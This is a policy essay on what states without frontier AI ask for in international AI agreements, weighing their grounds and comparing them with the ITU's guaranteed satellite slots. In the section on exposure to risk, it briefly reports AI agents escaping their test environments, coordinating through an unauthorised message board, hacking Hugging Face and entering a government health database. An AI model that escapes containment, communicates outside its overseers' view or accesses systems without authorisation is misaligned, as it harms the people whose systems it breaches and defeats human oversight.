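# Equity Claims of Latecomer States in International Frontier AI Agreements

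## Frontier AI, latecomer states and the agreements under discussion

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Unlike software built for a single job, such as reading X-rays, one frontier model can write code, answer medical questions and look for security holes in a network. Other developers usually match a frontier system at lower cost within a year or two, but by then more capable systems have taken its place.

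Few states host the companies that build such systems. These frontier states are chiefly the United States, home of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and China, home of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. A few others, such as France with Mistral AI and Canada with Cohere, host developers of strong models that trail the leaders. A latecomer state is one that enters the negotiations without the ability to build frontier AI. The category includes Finland and Singapore as well as Sierra Leone and Barbados, and its richer members may want quite different things from an agreement than its poorer ones.

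Cost is the most obvious barrier to developing frontier AI. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and a single run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, excluding failed experiments and salaries. Access to chips is a harder barrier to overcome. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips used for training, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced ones, and the US government has used export licences to decide who may buy them. Few researchers know how to train models at this scale, and most of them work for companies that already have the chips.

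According to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, said that many countries also lack the capacity to test models from elsewhere and to prepare for incidents such as cybersecurity breaches. He thinks people underrate this gap, and cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. Being able to test models matters even to a government that doesn't want to build its own, because a model that behaves well in English may behave worse in the languages its citizens speak.

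### What an agreement might contain

Proposals for an international agreement combine a few obligations in different ways, and most include testing. Before a developer releases a model, independent evaluators measure what it can do, for instance whether it can break into a network unaided, and compare the results with thresholds that governments have already agreed on. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), Rebecca Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, and Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister, ask for such testing and for developers to publish their safety protocols.

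Limits on training go further, because they bind a developer before the model exists. Governments could cap the compute (processing power) used in a single training run, or require developers to stop when a model shows a dangerous ability. Either rule needs inspection, because a government that suspects its rival of cheating has little reason to hold back. Large training runs need large data centres, which are hard to hide. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit, though rival states have not yet tried this on each other.

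Incident reporting agreements require the least of their signatories. Developers and governments tell one another when a model evades its controls or helps in an attack, much as airlines and regulators share reports of near misses.

States without frontier AI have no training runs to limit, but there are several reasons for them to sign these agreements. The harm crosses borders. As Gill put it, developers may build models in a couple of places, but "the risk can travel anywhere". A developer that faced strict limits at home could also look for a data centre in a state outside the agreement. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough compute can run them, make this problem worse because users anywhere can strip out the safeguards. States that don't develop AI still buy it, and governments acting together could refuse their markets to developers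 who ignore the rules. Finally, rules that two governments write for everyone have less legitimacy, which makes them easier to resent and break. These reasons do not apply equally to every state, and some latecomer states matter far more to enforcement than others.

A latecomer state that signs a frontier AI agreement takes on reporting and inspection duties with few trained staff, and it may help to entrench an order in which it remains a customer. Many therefore ask for benefit sharing, which covers any arrangement that gives other states part of AI's gains, whether as access to models, as resources such as compute and training, or as money. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) records that governments' requests at the UN General Assembly in September 2026 ranged from technology transfer to a say in the rules.

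### Where the talks stand in December 2026

No binding treaty on frontier AI exists, and as late as 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking governments to begin discussing something short of a treaty. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a treaty, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and sets no limits on frontier models. Governments have so far produced a forum and several declarations, and they are giving AI a great deal of attention. The president of the General Assembly counted 128 delegations that raised AI in the 2026 general debate, compared with five in 2022, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026).

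The forum is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly set up by resolution in 2025. The United Nations (2026) describes it as a platform where all governments meet companies, researchers and civil society to discuss cooperation on AI. El Salvador and Estonia, neither of them a frontier state, chaired the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, while Finlay and Bogantes Zamora put the number of countries at 170. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion on AI before.

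The first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance produced a non-binding summary by its two chairs, which is fairly direct on equity. The chairs observed an emerging agreement that countries need capacity as well as access, and that gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide "which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI" (quoted in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Before then, Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want a formal channel for bringing the findings of the UN's scientific panel on AI into the Dialogue, and a trust fund so that poorer governments can afford to attend.

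Finland and Norway took a different approach in September. On the 21st, the President of the Republic of Finland (2026) published their *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, a one-page appeal that any leader may sign. It contains three requests. Companies should develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN member states should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

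Leaders from 20 states and the European Commission signed at the launch, among them Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Kazakhstan, and by 20 November the signatories were 32 states and the Commission. Neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories, so the governments that signed at the launch were asking for control over companies that mostly operate outside their jurisdiction. The signatories also want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", a phrase latecomer governments will quote. However, the three requests cover access only to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation, which would help a state judge models built by others, and not to models, compute or money.

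Türkiye's president called for a UN convention on AI, and Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a framework convention on AI safety (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). A framework convention is a treaty that sets aims and institutions first and leaves detailed obligations to later protocols, as governments did with climate change. Balakrishnan thought it was too late to ask for a pause in development and preferred to create institutions that could set safeguards.

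Nine states and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security on 9 November (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed, but Google and the Chinese developers were not on that first list. The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to loss of control. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to keep the means to shut down models within their control, including during training. The states and companies also undertook to share information about serious incidents, but agreed only to explore whether to create a new mechanism for doing so.

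Sierra Leone was the only low-income state among the first nine. The text offers latecomer states little beyond a preamble calling for AI to be "widely available to all" and a wish to make evaluation methods and results more accessible across regions. The list has since grown to 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, by the count President Emmanuel Macron gave on 23 November. Macron also argued that developers should have to accept the principles as a condition of access to markets, which would give the voluntary text practical force. No government has yet announced such a condition.

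Macron was speaking by video to the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados co-hosted. There Guterres called on member states to begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the framework would give countries common safety measures and standards and similar ways of testing models, set minimum transparency requirements for developers, and have independent evaluators assess advanced models. It would also help countries that cannot carry out these measures alone. Guterres wanted the framework within a year, with credible independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

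Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the framework will also need his successor's support. Gill had already told reporters that "it's not a treaty, it's not regulation", describing it as a common reference from which countries could build their own safety arrangements. Even if the framework is completed within the year, it will therefore not oblige any frontier state to do anything. To help share AI resources, Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, and participants suggested regional pools of shared chips. The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which was not intended as a negotiated text, urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the Global South.

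The United States and China, the two governments whose consent matters most, are further apart than the declarations might suggest. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, at a Washington summit that otherwise brought no major breakthroughs. When they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump argued that rules might slow innovation down, whereas Xi wanted people to stay in control of AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary said afterwards that the two had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). At home, Washington has preferred a voluntary standard, the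 Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which the White House released in October with some of the leading AI companies. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a path towards self-regulation. The frontier states are therefore talking to each other and to their own companies, but not including other states.

The latecomer states also do not vote as a bloc, which matters for anyone drafting an agreement that treats them as a single party. In late November the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft resolution affirming the UN's role in international cooperation on non-military AI for development. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives the result as 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда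 при ООН* (2026) reports 42 abstentions and adds that the full Assembly will take up the draft in December. The United States, the European Union, Japan, Canada, Norway and Paraguay opposed it, several of them on procedural grounds. Cuba argued for a meaningful role for developing countries. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for developing countries to participate properly in the second Global Dialogue.

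Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argued in March that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the harm from inaction is too great to ignore. In the autumn, after a run of incidents and warnings from the industry, governments signed more texts than before but still accepted no binding obligation, which fits that view reasonably well. This matters for latecomer states because, if a treaty does come quickly after a disaster, its terms on sharing will probably be ones that have already been drafted.

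### Why satellites and the seabed come into it

Governments have twice before adopted guarantees for states that could not yet use a valuable resource. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, used to favour whichever state first filed for a place in geostationary orbit, the ring above the equator where a satellite appears stationary from the ground. Developing states feared that the orbit would be full before they could use it, and by 1988 they had won a plan that reserves a satellite position and a frequency band for each state, even if it has no satellite yet.

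The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treats the minerals of the seabed beyond national jurisdiction as the common heritage of mankind, and it created the International Seabed Authority to administer mining there. The convention originally promised developing states a share of the proceeds, reserved mining sites and access to the miners' technology, but the main industrial states rejected these terms, and governments rewrote them in 1994.

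The orbit and seabed regimes resemble AI in the bargaining position of the states involved. In each case a few states held the technology and wanted the others to agree to a set of rules, while the others asked for a future share before they were able to use one. Both regimes are also old enough to show what latecomers gained from the promises made to them, which cannot yet be checked for AI. The comparison is weaker in other respects, because companies built frontier AI with their own money on national territory, whereas no state made the orbit or the seabed. A model can also serve many users at once, unlike an orbital position.

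### The decisions a drafter faces

Drafters make their decisions in a rough order, because each one narrows the next. They first decide which states the agreement needs and what it needs them for. A state that could host a developer trying to avoid the rules can ask for more than one that could not. A state will accept no less than its outside option, which is what it can get by staying out.

It makes sense to choose what to share only after that, since a government that needs help with testing gains little from a dividend. The next steps are to decide who pays and then to settle the wording. An access guarantee is a treaty promise that a state may use a resource or technology whenever it is ready to, and in AI the drafter has to write one for a technology that will have changed several times before some states are ready. Voting rules come last, although delegations may well fight over them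 first. The drafter has to say which questions all states decide on equal terms and which the frontier states can block, and amendments to the sharing terms are the hardest of these.

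## What latecomer states ask for and how strong their grounds are

In September 2026, latecomer governments made five kinds of request at the UN General Assembly's annual debate and a Security Council meeting on frontier AI: use of models; compute and technology; money; freedom to develop AI later; and a say in the rules. Most speakers combined several. A drafter has to separate them, because each would place a different burden on the frontier states, which could grant one while refusing the rest.

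### The demands in the governments' own words

The most modest request is to be able to use the models. Tarique Rahman, the prime minister of Bangladesh, asked for affordable access to modern technologies for developing countries. Jahangir and Hendrix quote his warning to the Assembly: "We do not want today's digital divide to become tomorrow's artificial intelligence divide." Governments may also care about the terms of purchase. At the Bridgetown summit in November, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that her government should be able to cut off a developer's models in an emergency. "It has to be a condition of the sale," she said, according to allAfrica.

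Rahman also asked for skills and technology transfer, the handover of equipment, designs or know-how by sale or by obligation. With these, a state can adapt models or build its own instead of subscribing to whatever a supplier chooses to offer. Judith Suminwa Tuluka, the prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, linked the same ambition to her country's mines. allAfrica's *81e Assemblée générale de l'ONU, New York* (2026) reports a speech in which she said the country no longer wants to be merely the "sous-sol" (subsoil) of the world economy and intends to become a workshop, a laboratory and a sovereign partner.

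Latecomer states asked for less money than talk of equity might suggest. Suminwa backed the proposed UN fund for AI capacity. None of the governments that Jahangir and Hendrix quote asked for a share of AI companies' profits, an idea that has come mostly from researchers.

India most plainly claimed the right to develop AI later. Its external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem", which includes building its own models. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that he took calls to slow down seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports his reasoning that if a few states set the pace while restrictions hold the others back, existing gaps will widen and a safety agenda could become a strategy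 of exclusion.

Mottley told the Assembly that AI needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, wanted Africa to have a stake in AI rules and, in the same speech, asked for more African representation on the Security Council, according to ABC Color's *Sudáfrica reclama para África un papel en la gestión de minerales críticos* (2026). Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reports that DR Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, objected to developing countries becoming "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" and receiving standards they had little part in writing.

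The United States has rejected this last demand. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, telling the Security Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Under this position, latecomer states could discuss frontier AI but would have no body in which their votes would count.

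### Latecomers that fear regulation more than exclusion

In New York, Nigeria and Argentina worried instead that fear of AI would hold back their technological development. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, told the Assembly on behalf of President Bola Tinubu. He accepted that states could use AI to wage war, but wanted equal attention to how it could help health care, schools and farming. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia who no longer speaks for its government, made a similar point in Shanghai in July: "Governance is not about regulating at the very beginning" (Chen 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*).

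Argentina's president, Javier Milei, objects to regulation more generally. He told the Assembly that government control over AI innovation gives some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create", and he promised that companies would receive tax incentives, face no pre-emptive regulation and have limited liability if they operate AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

Nigeria could probably sign an agreement whose limits applied only to the very largest training runs. Argentina would be harder to accommodate, and its position conflicts with that of Barbados. When asked in Bridgetown, Mottley agreed that a developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. A treaty rule requiring this would remove part of what Milei is offering investors. Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which China initiated, so it has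 a second place to take its requests.

### AI as humanity's common property

The most ambitious argument is that AI already belongs to everyone. It relies on the legal principle of the common heritage of mankind, which governments devised for resources outside any state's territory. Under this principle, no state may claim ownership of the resource, an international body manages it on behalf of all, and everyone shares the gains, with particular regard for developing countries. The law of the sea convention applies the principle to the deep seabed. A 1979 agreement applies it to the Moon, but fewer than twenty states have joined, and the United States, Russia and China have not.

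The objection to the seabed comparison is that companies built frontier AI on national territory, whereas nobody made the seabed or its nodules, the potato-sized lumps of metal that miners hope to collect. Without the companies' models there would be nothing to divide, and a rule that took too much of the proceeds could leave less to divide in the future. Published research also differs from nodules because developers can learn from it without using it up.

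Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) give a careful reply in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*. Iason Gabriel works for Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would have to share. The paper argues that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, partly because developers draw on what it calls the global tree of knowledge. Generations of people built up that stock of mathematics, science and writing, often at public expense, and no company could have produced it alone. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do not propose public ownership of models.

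The philosopher Robert Nozick held that people who passively benefit from a public good do not usually owe anything for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers benefit actively, because they process public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell the result. In their view, anyone who profits from a shared practice in this way owes it a contribution. Researchers have traditionally contributed by publishing. Where publication would be dangerous, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh would accept useful tools and services instead.

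This reply is persuasive, but it gives latecomers less than common heritage would. Someone who owes a contribution still owns the product, and the argument leaves open the size of the contribution. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that those who contribute most may earn more, and reject only a right to exclusive benefit. The reasoning also applies to any technology that grew out of public science, including medicines and chips, so Switzerland and South Korea might hesitate to endorse it in a treaty.

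Existing law gives these claims similarly mixed support. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits, and René Cassin, one of the declaration's drafters, regarded science as part of the common heritage. But the same article also protects authors' material interests. The 1966 International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights made the right to benefit from science a treaty obligation. China has ratified it, but the United States has only signed it.

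### Payment for accepting limits

A state that accepts limits on AI makes others safer, and the case for compensation is that those who benefit should help to pay. Governments have paid for restraint before, most successfully when they phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A cap on training also favours whoever is ahead when it takes effect, because frontier states keep the models they have already trained and their developers keep customers who might have gone to a new rival. Dar's complaint about gatekeeping is strongest on this point.

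The obvious answer to latecomer states' claims is that a state that cannot train a frontier model, such as Sierra Leone, loses nothing by agreeing not to train one.

That is nearly right for Sierra Leone today, but a state's abilities can change over the life of an agreement. Suppose a government has a one in ten chance of being able to train above the cap before the agreement ends, and would gain $2 billion from doing so. Its promise costs it about $200 million on average. For a government with a one in a thousand chance, the same promise costs $2 million. Both have a real claim, but the claim of the state closer to the frontier is a hundred times larger. Compensation calculated this way would go mainly to countries such as India and South Korea, and very little would reach the poorest.

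Some disadvantages of an agreement would also come sooner, and they would affect poorer states even if those states never intend to train a model. If an agreement restricted open-weight models, hospitals and small firms that run them on their own machines would lose a cheap source of improvements. Slower progress at the frontier would delay the less expensive models that usually follow. Reporting and inspection would take up scarce staff.

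A drafter has to weigh these claims against what latecomers gain from the limits. If a cap prevents a serious cyberattack, Bangladesh is safer too. A state can therefore reasonably ask for compensation for its net loss, and some states may have none. Compensation should also end when the limits do, because states are then no longer giving anything up.

### Exposure to risks that others create

Dar told the Security Council that "the risks of uncontrolled AI would be borne by all", so a few companies or governments could not be left to decide how to manage them. Recent incidents have made these risks more concrete. The Center on International Cooperation recounts how, in July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On the day the Council met,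 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Although Australia is a rich ally of the United States, it had no more say over that agent than Barbados would have had.

Courts commonly order people to pay for harm they have caused but rarely for risk alone, which weakens latecomer states' claim to compensation for the risks of frontier AI. These states also buy the technology and want more of it, which undercuts their complaint that others forced the risk on them. Paying every exposed state would also not make any of them safer.

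International law offers a better response than a general payment. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. The UN's International Law Commission built on this in its 2001 draft articles on hazardous activities, under which a government should notify and consult states that an activity may affect before any harm occurs. The articles are not a treaty, but a drafter could adapt them to frontier AI without much difficulty.

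Compensation also has a precedent. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object is liable for damage it causes on the ground, whether or not anyone was at fault. When a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada asked for about 6 million Canadian dollars and the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million. Barbados would have a harder task than Canada, because everyone knew whose satellite it was, while a government seeking compensation for an AI attack would first have to trace it.

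Exposure to risk is also the best argument for a say in the rules. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh treat a claim to benefit from technology as separate from a claim to govern it, so a state could receive generous aid and still have a fair complaint about being excluded from governance. But exposure alone doesn't show how much say a state should have, and it justifies notice and a seat in the negotiations more clearly than a veto.

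### Minerals, data and labour

DR Congo mines more cobalt than any other country, and Suminwa linked that cobalt to AI infrastructure. Lamola did the same with Africa's minerals in general. Two civil society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, go further. Their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) lists underpaid labour, minerals, land, energy and water as things that communities in the South provide to the AI economy without the power to shape it. The argument is that if these communities helped to build AI, they should own some of the return.

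Suppliers usually get paid, however. Mining companies pay for licences and royalties, and the contractors that hire people to label data or rate a model's answers pay wages. Where the price is unfair, a government can seek a better mining contract or enforce its labour law without an AI treaty. Cobalt is also a weak example, because most of it goes into batteries. Suminwa herself listed the energy transition, electric transport and energy storage alongside AI, and proposed a UN framework for critical minerals, with protection for workers and a fairer division of the value added. Such a framework would be worth having, but it belongs mostly in a separate negotiation from one on frontier AI.

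Data is harder to dismiss in this way, since developers trained their models on the writing of millions of people whom they mostly did not pay. But payments in proportion to data would do little for latecomers, because English dominates online text and most of the money would go to rich countries. Speakers of many other languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles, have contributed less text. The UN's scientific panel on AI found in November that models still perform far worse in those languages and can be less safe.

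Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do not think a wage or royalty settles what is owed to the people who supply AI's inputs, such as miners, teachers and transport workers, because the payment may not be a fair return. Since nobody can work out each person's contribution, they conclude that distributing the benefits widely is the best practical way to honour all of them. This is sensible, but shares would then no longer depend on contribution, so a state that supplied cobalt would have no better claim than one that supplied nothing.

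Contribution does bear on how an agreement describes its payments. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, object that the word "sharing" may reflect dependency and that "benefits" appears to deny the extractive roots of the profits. The wording also matters in practice, because a government that regards its payment as a gift will find it easier to stop paying than one that has acknowledged a debt.

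### Plain need

The argument from need does not depend on who built AI. allAfrica's *From Ai to 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Guterres made it at the Geneva dialogue in July, when he pressed for greater accessibility for the billions of people who cannot use the technology. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that one person in ten lives on less than the equivalent of $3 a day, that two billion people have no internet access, and that a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before age five than one born in a high-income country. They use these figures to show that new technologies arrive in a world where many people's basic needs are unmet, and argue that those who can help without great sacrifice should do so.

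Latecomer states argue for sharing AI by comparing two inventions. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, kept their obstetric forceps secret for more than three generations while women and babies died in difficult births. Volvo let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt without royalties in 1959, and the design has since saved hundreds of thousands of lives. The comparison makes the case for sharing AI look slightly stronger than it is, because other carmakers paid for their own seat belts, whereas someone has to pay for the compute each time a frontier model answers a question.

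A sceptic can accept the claims about poverty and still doubt that poor people need AI, since a clinic without electricity needs electricity first. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that most ordinary uses of AI may not yet be necessary for securing human rights. Companies may also spread the technology without a treaty. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) take this objection seriously in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, noting that the main chatbots were already available in most countries.

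Availability is a low standard, because a chatbot is of little use to people who have no device or internet connection, or whose language it doesn't support. Dennis and colleagues think that deliberate sharing could bring the benefits of AI to poorer countries sooner and more reliably. Technology can also reach places where other help has stalled. Mobile phones, for example, brought information and some economic opportunity to low-income countries without institutions having to improve first.

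How much AI would help developing countries is very uncertain. The World Bank has said AI could let them achieve a century's worth of development within a decade if they close their gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. The IMF's estimate for sub-Saharan Africa is much smaller, at about 4% extra output over ten years under the right conditions, or roughly 0.4% a year. Both gains depend on conditions that many countries do not yet meet, so a claim based on need justifies spending on power, networks and training before it justifies a large grant of frontier compute.

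Claims based on need are also limited, because they end once a country has met its people's basic needs. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh therefore add a fairness argument, that nobody chooses where they are born and that technology should not deepen the consequences. Claims based on fairness do not end at that point, but fewer governments accept them as a reason to pay.

### Matching the grounds to the demands

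The table pairs each demand with the grounds that support it best.

| Demand | Best grounds | Who would owe it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of models | Need; the debt to shared knowledge | States and developers able to help | With or without a treaty |
| Compute and technology | Limits accepted, with compute as payment in kind; need, for basic infrastructure | Those who gain from the limits; donors | While the limits last; while the need lasts |
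| Money | Limits accepted; harm suffered; need | Different payers for each | Depends on the ground |
| Freedom to develop AI later | Limits accepted | All parties to the agreement | From the day the limits start |
| A say in the rules | Exposure to risk; being subject to the rules | The states that write the rules | From the start of negotiations |

Claims for money need the most care because a single fund could easily mix three different payments. Compensation for restraint should come from the states and developers that gain from it, and only states that accept the limits can claim it. Compensation for harm should come from whoever caused the harm, and a state that never signed may have just as good a claim. Aid for need should come from those able to give it, whether or not a treaty exists. If that aid is conditional on signing, poor people in states that don't sign will lose help because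 of their government's decision about something else.

Frontier compute is the demand with the weakest support in its own right. A government can justify it as compensation for accepting limits, or show that its researchers would use it well, but neither common heritage nor need gives every state an equal claim to advanced chips. Self-determination, which Dennis and colleagues list among the main motives for sharing, explains why governments want compute so much. It is a stronger reason not to obstruct a country that is building its own capacity than for others to fund that capacity.

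The strength of these grounds also varies among latecomer states. Finland has a good claim to a say in the rules but almost no claim based on need. India has a strong claim to keep its freedom to develop AI later, while Sierra Leone has a much stronger claim to aid. A clause that gave every state without frontier AI the same entitlement would give Singapore, a rich country, support meant for poor ones.

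## How guaranteed satellite slots were won and what they delivered

Governments have already used the ITU's satellite plans to try giving every state the same entitlement to a technology that few of them could use. The first plan dates from 1977 and the plan for ordinary telecommunications from 1988, so states have had decades to take up the slots reserved for them.

### Why places in the orbit are scarce

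Geostationary satellites fly about 35,800 km above the equator, where one orbit takes as long as one turn of the Earth, so a fixed dish can point at the same satellite for years. Radio interference limits how many satellites can share this ring, even though it is about 265,000 km long and a single degree spans more than 700 km. A dish takes in a cone of sky, and if two satellites inside the cone transmit on the same frequency, the receiver picks up both. Operators serving the same area on the same frequencies have usually kept their satellites two or three degrees apart, which leaves 120 to 180 places in the whole ring. Smaller dishes need wider gaps. Most of those places are useless to any one country, since a satellite over the mid-Pacific, for example, never rises above the horizon in Uganda. European and African countries lie on the same longitudes, so they want the same stretch.

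Outside the plans, ITU shares out this space first come, first served. A government that wants a satellite network files the details, and ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau publishes them and identifies the earlier filings that the network might disturb. The government must then negotiate with the states that made those filings. If it succeeds, ITU records its frequencies in a master register, and everyone who files later has to work around them. The government must put a satellite in place within seven years or lose its claim. In a guide to these rules, ITU describes the procedure as efficient when states file for genuine needs, because satellites then fill gaps in the orbit as those needs arise.

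By 1989 more than 100 communication satellites were working in the ring, according to *International Regulation of Satellite Telecommunications After the Space WARC* (Smith, 1989). Smith advised the US delegation and so saw the dispute from the side that wanted to keep the old rule. Most developing states had too little traffic to justify a satellite of their own and used Intelsat, an intergovernmental organisation that provided capacity worldwide. They feared that by the time they were ready for their own, the orbit would be full or entry too expensive. They considered the filing rule inherently discriminatory. It made no distinction by wealth, but early users could choose the best positions, while newcomers had to pay for the engineering needed to fit between them.

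### From the Bogotá Declaration to the first plans

In the boldest challenge, the Bogotá Declaration of 3 December 1976, eight equatorial states (Brazil, Colombia, Congo, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya, Uganda and Zaire, now DR Congo) claimed sovereignty over the parts of the geostationary orbit above their territory. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids states to appropriate outer space, but the eight replied that nobody had defined where outer space begins. They also argued that the orbit exists only because of the Earth's gravity and is therefore a natural resource of the countries beneath it. Under the declaration, placing a satellite over Ecuador would require Ecuador's permission, and the stretches above the high seas would be the common heritage of mankind.

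The argument from gravity is weak, because the mass of the whole Earth holds a satellite in place, not just the land beneath it. The claim also offered nothing to developing states away from the equator. Instead of waiting behind the United States for a slot, Egypt would have had to pay Kenya or Uganda for one. Governments with satellites kept operating them without asking permission, although Colombia's 1991 constitution still counts a segment of the orbit as part of the country. The declaration probably still helped latecomers, because it made a plan that only reserved a place for everyone look moderate.

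That more moderate demand already had a basis in ITU's convention, which since 1973 had described radio frequencies and the geostationary orbit as limited natural resources to which countries should have equitable access. The present text, Article 44 of the ITU constitution, also mentions the special needs of developing countries. Henri, then head of ITU's space services department, explains in the lecture *Orbit/Spectrum International Regulatory Framework* (2014) that members took this principle more seriously as the orbit grew congested, and that this led to the plans.

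States first won guaranteed slots for satellites that broadcast directly to homes. Hardly anyone was broadcasting this way in 1977, so a plan would displace few operators. A conference that year gave every state in Europe, Africa, Asia and Australasia an orbital position and a set of television channels, whether or not it had a satellite. Foggia and Mendas, engineers at the satellite operator Eutelsat, recount in *Effective space plans for satellite connectivity and broadcasting* that the Americas stayed outside the plan until a regional conference in 1983.

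ITU keeps the broadcasting plans in two annexes to its Radio Regulations, the binding treaty on the use of frequencies. Appendix 30 covers signals from satellites to viewers, and Appendix 30A covers signals up to the satellites. A state in Europe or Africa now normally has ten channels at one position, and a state in Asia or the Pacific has twelve. In the Americas, every state has at least one entry, but the shares are very unequal. The status report that ITU (2023) prepared for its governing council lists one position for Barbados and sixteen for the United States, in eight closely spaced pairs.

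### What each side gave up in 1985 and 1988

Telephone and data traffic was harder to plan, because satellites were already carrying it commercially. Delegates from more than 100 countries spent six weeks on the question in Geneva in 1985 and another six in 1988. Developing states wanted ITU to give each country an orbital position and frequencies, regardless of current need. According to Smith, developed states objected that this would waste capacity on countries that couldn't use it, and would tie a plan meant to last for decades to the technology of the day. They argued that better satellites would make room for everybody anyway.

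The developed states eventually accepted a worldwide plan with a place for each member, which they had opposed on principle. But the plan, Appendix 30B, covers only 800 MHz in each direction, in bands that commercial operators had barely begun to use. The neighbouring bands at 4 and 6 GHz and at 11 to 14 GHz, where most existing satellites operated, remained first come, first served, with some improvements to the procedure.

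Developing states also accepted that an allotment, the reserved position and frequencies, would serve only the holder's own territory. Other operators could add networks in the planned bands as long as they protected the allotments, a permission that seemed harmless in 1988 but later caused most of the damage. The equatorial states got no recognition of their claim. The industrial countries gave up rather little, since no operator lost a working satellite or access to the busiest frequencies.

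### What an allotment contains and how a state uses it

Uganda's allotment shows what the 1988 guarantee provides. It reserves a position at 31.5° east, almost directly overhead, for a beam that may cover only Uganda. It also includes 800 MHz for uplink and 800 MHz for downlink, each split into 300 MHz in a lower band and 500 MHz in a higher one. That is enough for about twenty of the 36 MHz channels that commercial satellites commonly use.

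ITU based the plan on standard assumptions about power, antennas and dish sizes to treat states alike. Wang, the ITU official in charge of the plans, stresses in the presentation *BSS & FSS Plans* that the rules protect even unused entries from harmful interference. This protection is central to the guarantee because, under first come, first served, a state with no satellite and no plans for one has nothing to protect.

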